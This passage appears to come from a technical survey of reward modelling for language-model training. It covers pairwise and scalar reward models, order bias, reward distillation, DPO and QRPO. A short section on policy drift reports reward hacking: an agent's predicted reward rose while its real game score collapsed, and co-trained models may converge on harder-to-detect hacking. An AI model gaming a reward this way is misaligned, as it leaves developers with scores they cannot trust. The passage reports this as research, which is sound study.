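The lead of ByteDance's joint model is less certain than it appears in the table, because the model's figures combine two passes, one for each order of the responses. On unfamiliar prompts it scored 74.4% in one order and 70.5% in the other, slightly below the scalar model. On RewardBench the two models scored about the same. The joint model also uses the language model's original output layer to answer "yes" or "no". Scalar models normally replace that layer, so some of the joint model's lead may come from keeping it.

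The vehicle images suit direct comparison unusually well. Each pair shows the same vehicle in the same frame. Software made one image worse by giving the video generator less guidance, and no person labelled the pairs. The scalar model was also at a disadvantage because its last layer limited every score to between 0 and 1. The gap between two scores could not exceed 1, so the model could not give any label a probability above 73%, and even the easiest pairs kept producing a sizeable gradient.

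Jian and colleagues' result is the best controlled of the three, since the same weights did both tasks. Some of the difference could still come from ties, which are common when a judge gives round-number scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language models as judges and found that both were more accurate at comparing than at scoring. The stronger judge's rankings were 1.4 points more accurate than the weaker one's, but its scores were 1.8 points less accurate. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its scores left half of the relevant pairs tied, compared with 2.7% for its rankings.

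### Preferences that form a cycle

In the earlier example of a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two votes to one. A joint model can fit all three results by giving each an $s$ of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. No scalar model can, because its score gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, whereas these three values add up to about 2.08.

A model doesn't have to read the responses together to represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests the General Preference Model, which reads each response separately but gives it a vector of length 1 instead of a single score. In two dimensions, the vector is a point on a circle at some angle $\theta$, and the score for a pair is

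$$s(A,B) = \sin(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

If responses A, B and C are evenly spaced around the circle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount. Swapping two responses flips the sign of the score, so their order doesn't affect which one is preferred. Longer vectors combine several circles, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small learned component that sets each circle's weight from the prompt.

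On datasets of cyclic preferences, the General Preference Model predicted almost every preference correctly. The Bradley-Terry model did much worse, which is unavoidable because one set of scores can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three. The test pairs were new but came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the experiment shows that the General Preference Model can represent cycles, but not how often people's preferences form them.

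### When the order changes the answer

A left-to-right language model processes the first response before the second, so it doesn't treat the two positions alike. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by asking three general vision-language models to compare pairs of images in both orders. The last column below follows from the other two, because a model that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is right in exactly one order.

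| Model | Average accuracy | Verdict changed with the order | Accuracy where it did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |

Average accuracy can hide a model's sensitivity to response order. Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.3% in one order and 51.5% in the other, but it changed its verdict on more than half of the pairs when the order was swapped. Random verdicts would have changed on about half. The two better models were about equally accurate on pairs where their verdicts stayed the same in both orders, so the larger model's advantage came mostly from changing its verdict less often.

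These models had no special training in comparison, and a trained joint model should be more consistent. ByteDance's model still differed by 3.9 points between the two orders on unfamiliar prompts, although Xu and colleagues had trained it to resist order effects. They put both orders of every pair in the same batch and added a small penalty on the squared difference between the two predictions. When they used the model, they averaged the predictions:

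$$P(A \succ B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{first is better} \mid A, B) + P(\text{second is better} \mid B, A)\big]$$

Two identical responses then get exactly 0.5, however strongly the model favours one position. *ReinDriveGen* averages the log-odds instead:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{s(A,B) - s(B,A)}{2}\right)$$

If a model favours whichever image comes first, with $s(A,B) = 2$ and $s(B,A) = 1$, the formula gives A a 62% chance of being better and B 38%. The predictions can no longer contradict each other, but each comparison requires two evaluations.

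Some joint models write out their reasoning before they choose, including ones that Wang and colleagues trained on annotators' written justifications. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a model by reinforcement learning. To discourage order effects, they introduced a reward that the model receives only if it picks the right response in both orders.

### The cost of comparing a group

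Methods such as GRPO sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and need a reward for every one. A scalar model scores the group in $G$ evaluations. Comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ evaluations, or twice as many if the model reads each pair in both orders.

| Responses in the group | Scores | Comparisons | Evaluations in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
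| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Bai and colleagues trained image generators with groups of 24 images, and give the computation needed to compare pairs as one reason for scoring images individually. Comparing pairs takes less computation if the model combines the responses late in the network. *ReinDriveGen* passes each image through its large network once, and only a small network on top processes the pairs. The number of passes through the large network therefore grows only in proportion to $G$, but that network can't compare the two images in detail.

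*ReinDriveGen* computes each candidate's reward by counting how many of the other 15 it beats with a predicted probability above 0.85. These win rates rank the candidates within a group but can't show whether the whole group has improved, so the researchers had to track progress by comparing new videos with videos from the model before reinforcement learning. Win rates also discard cycles. In the earlier example, A, B and C would get equal win rates because each wins one comparison and loses one. The researchers found that training on win rates produced more realistic vehicles than training on scalar scores, but they support this with example images instead of measurements.

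There are several ways to avoid comparing every pair.

*A knockout tournament* finds a winner among $n$ responses with $n-1$ comparisons, and best-of-n needs only the winner. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues warn that the winner may depend on the bracket. With the cycle above, for example, the response that sits out the first match always wins.

*A fixed opponent* for each prompt reduces the number of comparisons to one per response. Xu and colleagues used this method to train a 70-billion-parameter policy, with the predicted chance of beating the opponent as the reward. The policy scored 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 after ordinary PPO. Results on public tests were mixed, with a gain of 3 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and a loss of 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. In experiments with a smaller policy, the overall score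 depended on the choice of opponent. It was 39.2 with a single sampled response, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. The team thinks the scalar model that picked the opponents became less reliable as it chose from more responses.

*Reading the whole group of responses at once* takes a single long pass. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to score and rank a list of responses this way. Its accuracy on the paper's own benchmark was 81.9%, and fell to 73.2% when it was trained on pairs instead of lists. The benchmark consists of ranked lists, which favours the model trained on lists.

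### Turning comparisons into single scores

Another solution is to use comparisons only in training and produce a model that scores responses singly. Xu and colleagues fitted a scalar model, $r_p$, to their joint model's predictions with a squared error on the reward gap:

$$L = \Big(P(y \succ y^*) - \big[r_p(y) - r_p(y^*)\big]\Big)^2$$

where $y^*$ is the fixed opponent. If the joint model gives $y$ an 80% chance of winning, training moves the gap towards 0.8. As printed, this loss has a flaw. Two identical responses have a target of 0.5, but their gap is always 0. Subtracting 0.5 from the target or replacing the probability with its log-odds would remove the mismatch.

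The team used the scalar model to supply the targets for PPO's critic, the network that predicts the expected reward, while the joint model still supplied the policy's reward. This version scored 2.3 to 3.1 points lower on five of six internal tests, and 0.4 points higher on the sixth, than a version whose critic could read the opponent's response and learned from the joint model's reward. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the conversion to a scalar model, which has to predict the result of a comparison without reading the two responses together. The experiment also changed what the critic could read, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the conversion.

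Jian and colleagues train their text-generating judge to score one response at a time from comparison labels, without a joint model. For each pair, the judge writes several evaluations of each response, each ending in a score. An evaluation of the chosen response gets a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average score, and an evaluation of the rejected response gets one if its score is below the chosen response's average score. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger margin.

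Suppose three evaluations of the better leap-year response, A, give it 8, 7 and 5, and three evaluations of B give it 6, 6 and 3. B's average is 5, so A's evaluations get rewards of 1.4, 1.2 and 0. A's average is about 6.7, so B's get 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4. Reinforcement learning then makes the evaluations with higher rewards more likely, without a person having to decide what score either response deserves.

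The team compared these judges with Bradley-Terry models trained on the same pairs. For the last column, each model chose the best of eight responses from a small language model. The column shows how often the chosen response beat one from GPT-4.1-nano.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Win rate, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 86.3 | 70.3 | 14.7% |
| PaTaRM, 8 billion | 84.3 | 78.7 | 20.0% |
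| Bradley-Terry, 14 billion | 89.9 | 70.9 | 15.7% |
| PaTaRM, 14 billion | 87.2 | 80.3 | 20.3% |

Choosing at random gave a win rate of 14.2%, so the Bradley-Terry models hardly helped here. When the responses came from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, the judges led by less than one point. Their advantage may also come more from written reasoning than from how they use the labels. Before any reward training, the 8-billion-parameter language model scored 71.0 on RM-Bench, higher than the Bradley-Terry model built on it. The judges also began by imitating evaluations written by a 72-billion-parameter model, and the Bradley-Terry models did not use those evaluations. In policy training, each step took about 25% longer with the 8-billion-parameter judge than with a Bradley-Terry model of the same size.

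Bai and colleagues use almost the same rule to score images. They first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry probability, which keeps rising as the gap between scores widens, and the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. They prevented this by giving a fixed reward for clearing the other image's average by a set margin. But when Jian and colleagues used a fixed reward, their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. Giving larger margins a slightly higher reward prevented the collapse.

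A model trained on pairs can still give two images the same individual score. Before any reward training, Bai and colleagues' model gave both images the same score in 40.9% of pairs on one benchmark and 56.6% on another. After training, those shares fell to 12.2% and 20.7%.

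## Training the reward model first, then distilling it into the policy

Developers normally finish training the reward model before they use its scores to train the policy. They can then train the policy with reinforcement learning or *reward distillation*, a supervised regression that makes the policy's log-probabilities reproduce the scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparison labels. In most of the experiments below, scoring fresh responses with a reward model improved the policy more than changing the loss did.

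### The standard order

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the usual pipeline as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. After the fine-tuning, a team takes five steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the human labels with a pairwise or pointwise loss.
2. Check its predictions on labels left out of its training data.
3. Freeze its weights.
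4. Score responses, either new ones from the policy or ones from a stored dataset.
5. Train the policy on the scores.

Freezing the reward model gives the policy a fixed target. If the average score then rises from 1 to 1.5, the policy must have changed. If the reward model were still training, the scores might have risen because the reward model changed. Checking the reward model first also lets a team discard a bad one before using computation to train the policy.

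Training the reward model first also lets a team train the policy on more responses than people could label, because the reward model can score as many as the policy can generate. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out that a team can score a stored set of responses once, in advance and in parallel. This is much faster than generating new responses during training.

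The reward model can be larger than the policy, because the finished chatbot runs without it. How much the extra size helps depends on the task. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) used reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much larger than the policy did no better than one of the same size, and a much smaller one did about as well.

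A separate reward model is also easier to regularise, because a team can stop its training early to keep the reward gaps finite without also cutting short the policy's training. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) add a second loss that trains the reward model to generate the winning responses as well as score them. This preserves the model's general language ability, which should help it score unfamiliar responses accurately. They then train the policy to match the reward model's gaps and learn from the preference labels at the same time, without a reference policy.

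### When the policy drifts away from the reward model

A frozen reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training data, and training the policy moves its responses away from that data. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example from Atari games, in which a new agent was trained from scratch using a fully trained, frozen reward model. The return predicted by the reward model kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. *CoRe* (2026) reports the same pattern in a video generator, whose reward rose as its image quality declined.

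The most direct remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formalises this. In each round, the current policy generates responses to a prompt, a labeller judges them, and the learner refits the reward model on all the labels so far, then derives the next policy from the original reference policy rather than the latest one. Companies repeat the cycle more slowly. Nie and colleagues took Meta's chat characters through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before launch.

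Collecting new labels is slow and expensive, so some methods update the reward model using existing labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains it after every few policy updates, giving more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is likely to produce. If the policy has become more concise, for example, comparisons between concise responses count for more. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the method requires the probability of each labelled response under the model that wrote it, and reweighting can't help if the policy now produces responses unlike any in the labelled data.

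Joint training updates the reward model and the policy together. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the policy samples a group of responses to each prompt at every step. The reward model learns from the group, then supplies the rewards for the policy's update. *CoRe* continually refits its reward model on the generator's latest videos with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes joint training that uses human demonstrations instead of comparison labels. It alternates between improving the policy and improving a reward function under which the demonstrations would be good choices.

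Updating the reward model more often doesn't by itself add human judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that train the reward model and the policy as opponents, so that the reward model has to correct the weaknesses the policy exploits. It warns that the two may converge on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. A rising score would be poor evidence that this hasn't happened, because scores from before and after a reward model update aren't comparable.

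### The policy that a reward model implies

With a KL penalty, every reward model has exactly one best policy. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

As in the earlier example with three responses, the solution reweights the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

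The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the objective has its only maximum at $\pi^*$, where it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$.

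Conversely, any policy $\pi$ is the best policy for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which researchers call its *implicit reward*. If training triples the probability of response A relative to the reference policy and leaves B's unchanged, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by $\beta\log 3$. The remaining term in the reward equation, $\beta\log Z(x)$, is the same for every response to a prompt, so it is a prompt-only offset.

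PPO and similar methods approach $\pi^*$ by sampling responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward distillation uses the formula directly by training the policy until its implicit reward matches the reward model's score.

### Matching reward gaps

Fisch and colleagues match the difference between two scores, with the loss

$$L = \left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)^2$$

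Both responses have the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels, as does any offset in the reward model that depends only on the prompt. The pair needs no human label, and the order of the responses doesn't matter.

If the reward model scores leap-year response A one point above B and $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is zero when the two log-ratios differ by $1/0.5 = 2$. The ratio of A's probability to B's should then be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy gave them equal probabilities, A should become 7.4 times as likely as B. If it made B four times as likely as A, A should become about 1.8 times as likely as B. Unlike a comparison label, the score gap sets a finite target, so if training overshoots to a log-ratio difference of 3, the next update brings it back towards 2.

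Other losses can also distill the reward model into the policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) define a family that includes any loss that is zero only when the two gaps agree. One member, REBEL, uses squared error, like the loss of Fisch and colleagues. Another, preference distillation, first converts both gaps into Bradley-Terry probabilities, so a reward gap of 1 becomes a soft label of 73% for the better response.

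Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising their loss gives exactly $\pi^*$, whether or not the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that the training pairs cover every possible response, which no real dataset does. With a single pair, the loss determines only the ratio between the policy's probabilities for the two responses. In the example with equal reference probabilities, the loss is zero for a policy that gives A 70% and B 9.5%, and also for one that gives A 1% and B 0.14% and puts the rest on responses that never appear in the data. Ruling out the second policy requires pairs that link A or B to other responses.

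### Matching single rewards

A pointwise version would fix the level of each response and need only one response per prompt. Write $\rho$ for the response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The loss is then

$$L = \big(\beta\rho + \beta\log Z(x) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

But now $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0, and set $\beta = 1$. Then

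$$Z = 0.5e^1 + 0.5e^0 = 1.86, \qquad \log Z = 0.62$$

The targets for the log-ratios are $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$ and $0 - 0.62 = -0.62$. Multiplying 0.5 by $e^{0.38}$ and $e^{-0.62}$ gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to 1. Without $\log Z$, the targets would be 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 1.36 and 0.5 that no policy can reach. With equal weight on the two responses, the regression would then give probabilities of about 0.66 and 0.34.

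For a language model, the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over too many responses to list. $Z(x)$ is also the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, so a team could estimate it from a sample. But *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that if the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $10^{40}$ samples. This is because the average depends almost entirely on responses that score around ten standard deviations above the mean, and a realistic sample contains none of them.

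#### Replacing the reward with its rank

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that beats 95% of them gets 0.95. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like, and the constant follows from an integral:

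$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77 for every prompt. A response at the 95th percentile has a target log-ratio of $(0.95 - 0.77)/0.1 = 1.8$, so the policy should make it about six times as likely. Responses below the 77th percentile should become less likely, and the best response should become only ten times as likely. The resulting policy resembles best-of-n with $n = 1/\beta + 1 = 11$.

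A quantile depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses to one prompt, so adding the same offset to every score for that prompt has no effect, nor does stretching or compressing the scores. Using quantiles also discards the sizes of the reward gaps. QRPO's target for the best response is the same whether that response is far better than the others or only slightly better.

The team still has to estimate the quantile, which it does before training by scoring 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt. A dataset of human ratings is not enough for this, because something must also score the reference responses. For its best models on Magpie-Air, one of its two chat datasets, the team used a single reference response per prompt. The estimated quantile is then 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, so the pointwise target is the result of a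 comparison.

#### Estimating the constant when rewards are bounded

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, keep the original reward and estimate the constant by sampling. Their method, A\*-PO, trains models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. They write the constant as the highest value the objective can reach:

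$$V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$$

In the first stage, the reference policy answers each problem eight times. With $\beta = 0.5$, each correct answer contributes $e^2$, or about 7.4, to the average and each incorrect one contributes 1. No rare response can dominate the average, so eight samples give a reasonable estimate. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 2.6 and $V^*$ is about 0.48. In the second stage, the current policy writes one answer to each problem, and a regression moves $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ towards $r - V^*$. In this example, the target is 0.52 for a correct answer and −0.48 for an incorrect one.

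In practice, Brantley and colleagues lower $\beta$ to 0.001 for the second stage but keep the estimate from the first. With this smaller $\beta$, the exact constant for the problem above would be about 0.999, so the estimate of 0.48 no longer normalises the policy. It works more like the baseline in ordinary reinforcement learning, making correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

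A\*-PO saves time because it needs neither a critic nor several new answers per problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way for 11 hours solved 76.2% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. PPO reached 74.4% and GRPO 73.2%, each after about 20 hours. With smaller models the accuracies were nearly equal, but A\*-PO was still faster. The rewards came from checking answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight samples would be enough with a learned reward model, whose scores can have long tails.

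### Skipping the reward model

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the policy's implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of a reward model's score:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. As in pairwise distillation, $Z(x)$ cancels. Training requires only the comparisons, the policy and a frozen reference policy, with no reward model to fit and no new responses to generate. This simplicity made the method popular, including for training large models such as Llama 3.

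A policy trained directly with the pairwise loss can keep lowering it by widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Fisch and colleagues analyse the case where each response appears in only one pair and the policy can set every response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen ones' stay above zero, however small they are, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that nobody has judged.

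Suppose the reference policy gives response A 40%, response B 40% and all other responses 20%, and a labeller prefers A. With $\beta = 0.5$, the losses for two possible policies are:

| Policy | A | B | All others | DPO loss | Distillation loss (reward gap of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 79% | 1% | 20% | 0.107 | 1.4 |
| Degenerate | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% | 0.010 | 13 |

DPO's loss is ten times lower for the policy that almost never gives the preferred answer. Increasing $\beta$ changes how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but not where it ends. Distillation penalises the degenerate policy heavily because its gap far exceeds the target. However, the distillation loss can still be zero for a policy that makes both responses rare in the right ratio.

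Fisch and colleagues also analyse a simple language model that picks each word independently. If the chosen response is "the Earth turns" and the rejected one is "the Sun turns", DPO raises the probability of "Earth", the only word that appears in just the chosen response. Training eventually makes "Earth Earth Earth" the most likely output and drives the probability of the chosen response towards zero. Real language models use context, so they don't necessarily fail this way, but researchers have often seen the probability of chosen responses fall during DPO.

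In practice, developers stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, and shared parameters link the probabilities of similar responses. Llama 3 went through several rounds of DPO, each with new responses from the latest model. DPO can therefore work even though its loss has degenerate optima, but the loss provides little protection against them if training goes on too long.

### Policies trained with and without a reward model

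#### Skewed preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested whether distillation copes better with biased data. They relabelled comparisons of Reddit post summaries with an "oracle" reward model, which they treated as the truth. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% across the sets. The oracle tended to score longer summaries higher, so the sets in which shorter summaries won most often were the most misleading.

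Distillation from a single reward model produced policies with higher oracle scores than DPO or IPO on the sets where the longer summary won at most half of the time, even though the reward model had learned from the same skewed pairs. Distillation also beat both methods when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. Adding a penalty to DPO to keep the policy near the reference gave no comparable benefit, so the reward model itself seems to have mattered.

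An ensemble of five reward models did best on the datasets that favoured short summaries. Each model learned from a subset with a different length bias. On each batch, the policy trained towards whichever model it already matched most closely, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The closest model often had the opposite length bias to the data. The researchers knew that length was the problem and chose the subsets accordingly, so the result is weaker evidence about how the method handles biases that a team hasn't identified.

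Distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared on unskewed data. The team trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had a Gemini model judge their responses side by side. The policy distilled from one reward model and the DPO policy each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. The policy distilled from an ensemble won 49.7% of the time, against 46.9% for DPO.

#### Pointwise against pairwise distillation

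Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and with REBEL's pairwise distillation. They trained 225 models with each method and chose the best on validation data. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the rewards for chat and ranked the pairs for DPO. The first four rows show win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, corrected for response length. The last row shows the share of tests that the model's programs passed.

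| Task | Starting model | DPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode programming | 20.9 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO beat REBEL in every row and DPO in all but one. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this partly to the pointwise target. A pairwise loss can widen the gap between two responses by making both less likely, which moves probability to responses outside the data, while a pointwise loss gives each response its own target. But QRPO also replaced the scores with quantiles, while REBEL used the raw scores. Testing a pairwise regression on quantiles would show how much of the gain comes from fitting each response separately.

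QRPO and REBEL also showed less length bias than DPO. ArmoRM's training included a correction for length. The team suspects that ArmoRM's scores carry this correction into the policy, and that it is lost when the scores are reduced to which response is better.

#### Fresh responses

Each of these methods can train on a fixed batch of responses or on new responses from the latest policy. Kim and colleagues tried both approaches, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 32.0%. ArmoRM labelled the pairs for DPO here too, so both methods in the table depended on a reward model.

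| Method, after three passes or rounds | Fixed responses | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 44.0% |

New responses improved both methods, but they improved distillation more. With new responses, the two methods performed similarly, and distillation was slightly ahead without the length correction (44.1% against 43.5%).

Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to *coverage*. A slightly better policy produces more of the responses that distinguish a good policy from the best one, so each batch is more informative than the last. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until the batch size or the reward model's error limits it. Distillation has an advantage here because it trains on the exact reward gap, whereas DPO has to infer the gap from noisy wins and losses.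 But distillation can't correct mistakes in the reward model.

Repeated rounds can weaken the KL penalty if the team also replaces the reference policy each time. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reward gap of 1, the first round multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^2$. Each later round applies the same factor again, so after five rounds the total is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring response, as if there were no KL penalty. REBEL replaces the reference policy each round, and its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and slipped to 42.9% by the fifth. When part of the reward already built into the policy was subtracted, the win rate improved through all five rounds, to 44.1%. The differences are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

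#### Direct and reinforcement learning on HelpSteer2

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning from the same 70-billion-parameter starting model. They trained DPO on the human comparisons with the ordinary, margin and scaled losses. For reinforcement learning, they used their best reward model with either PPO or the simpler policy-gradient method REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline.

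| Policy | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 1,729 |
| DPO, ordinary | 52.8 | 40.4 | 1,502 |
| DPO, margin | 52.6 | 41.1 | 1,497 |
| DPO, scaled | 52.9 | 41.0 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 85.0 | 57.6 | 2,200 |

The three DPO losses gave nearly the same results. All three policies scored higher than the starting model on AlpacaEval but slightly lower on Arena Hard, where the difference was within the margin of error. REINFORCE scored much higher on both benchmarks. It also produced the longest responses, and the language models used as judges often favour length, but its lead on AlpacaEval remained after correcting for length.

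This comparison of reinforcement learning with DPO doesn't isolate the value of a separate reward model. The reward model had learned from the helpfulness ratings before it learned from the preference comparisons, so reinforcement learning used more human judgements than DPO did. Reinforcement learning also trained the policy on new responses, four per prompt with REINFORCE, while DPO used the 6,766 stored pairs.

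### Why two stages can beat one

It is surprising that a reward model helps at all, since both methods start from the same comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training labels do, and new responses from the policy add none. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the optimum for both.

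They then tested this by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, keeping everything as equal as they could. The reward model and the policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. The second stage also used DPO. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. This two-stage policy clearly beat one trained with DPO on the human comparisons for the same number of steps. One round of the same procedure, with no new human labels, also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO.

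Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of training a reward model first. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which suggests that the extra responses don't simply make the optimisation easier. The advantage remained when all the training summaries came from a single model, which suggests that reward models aren't better only because they can learn from more varied data. Both routes used the same KL penalty, so a weaker penalty in DPO can't be the whole reason either.

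They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and the second stage then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. This restriction makes up for the lack of new information. DPO has to find a good policy among all the policies that fit the labels, including many that are not optimal for any simple rule.

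Two of their results support this explanation. First, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than a policy's implicit reward did, although both were trained from the same checkpoint on the same data. It was also better at picking the best of many summaries. Second, a much smaller reward model picked the best summary about as well as one the size of the policy, as we would expect if judging summaries is easier than writing them. Neither result directly shows that the second stage searches a smaller set of policies, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If the explanation is right, a separate reward model should help less on tasks where judging a response is as hard as producing it.
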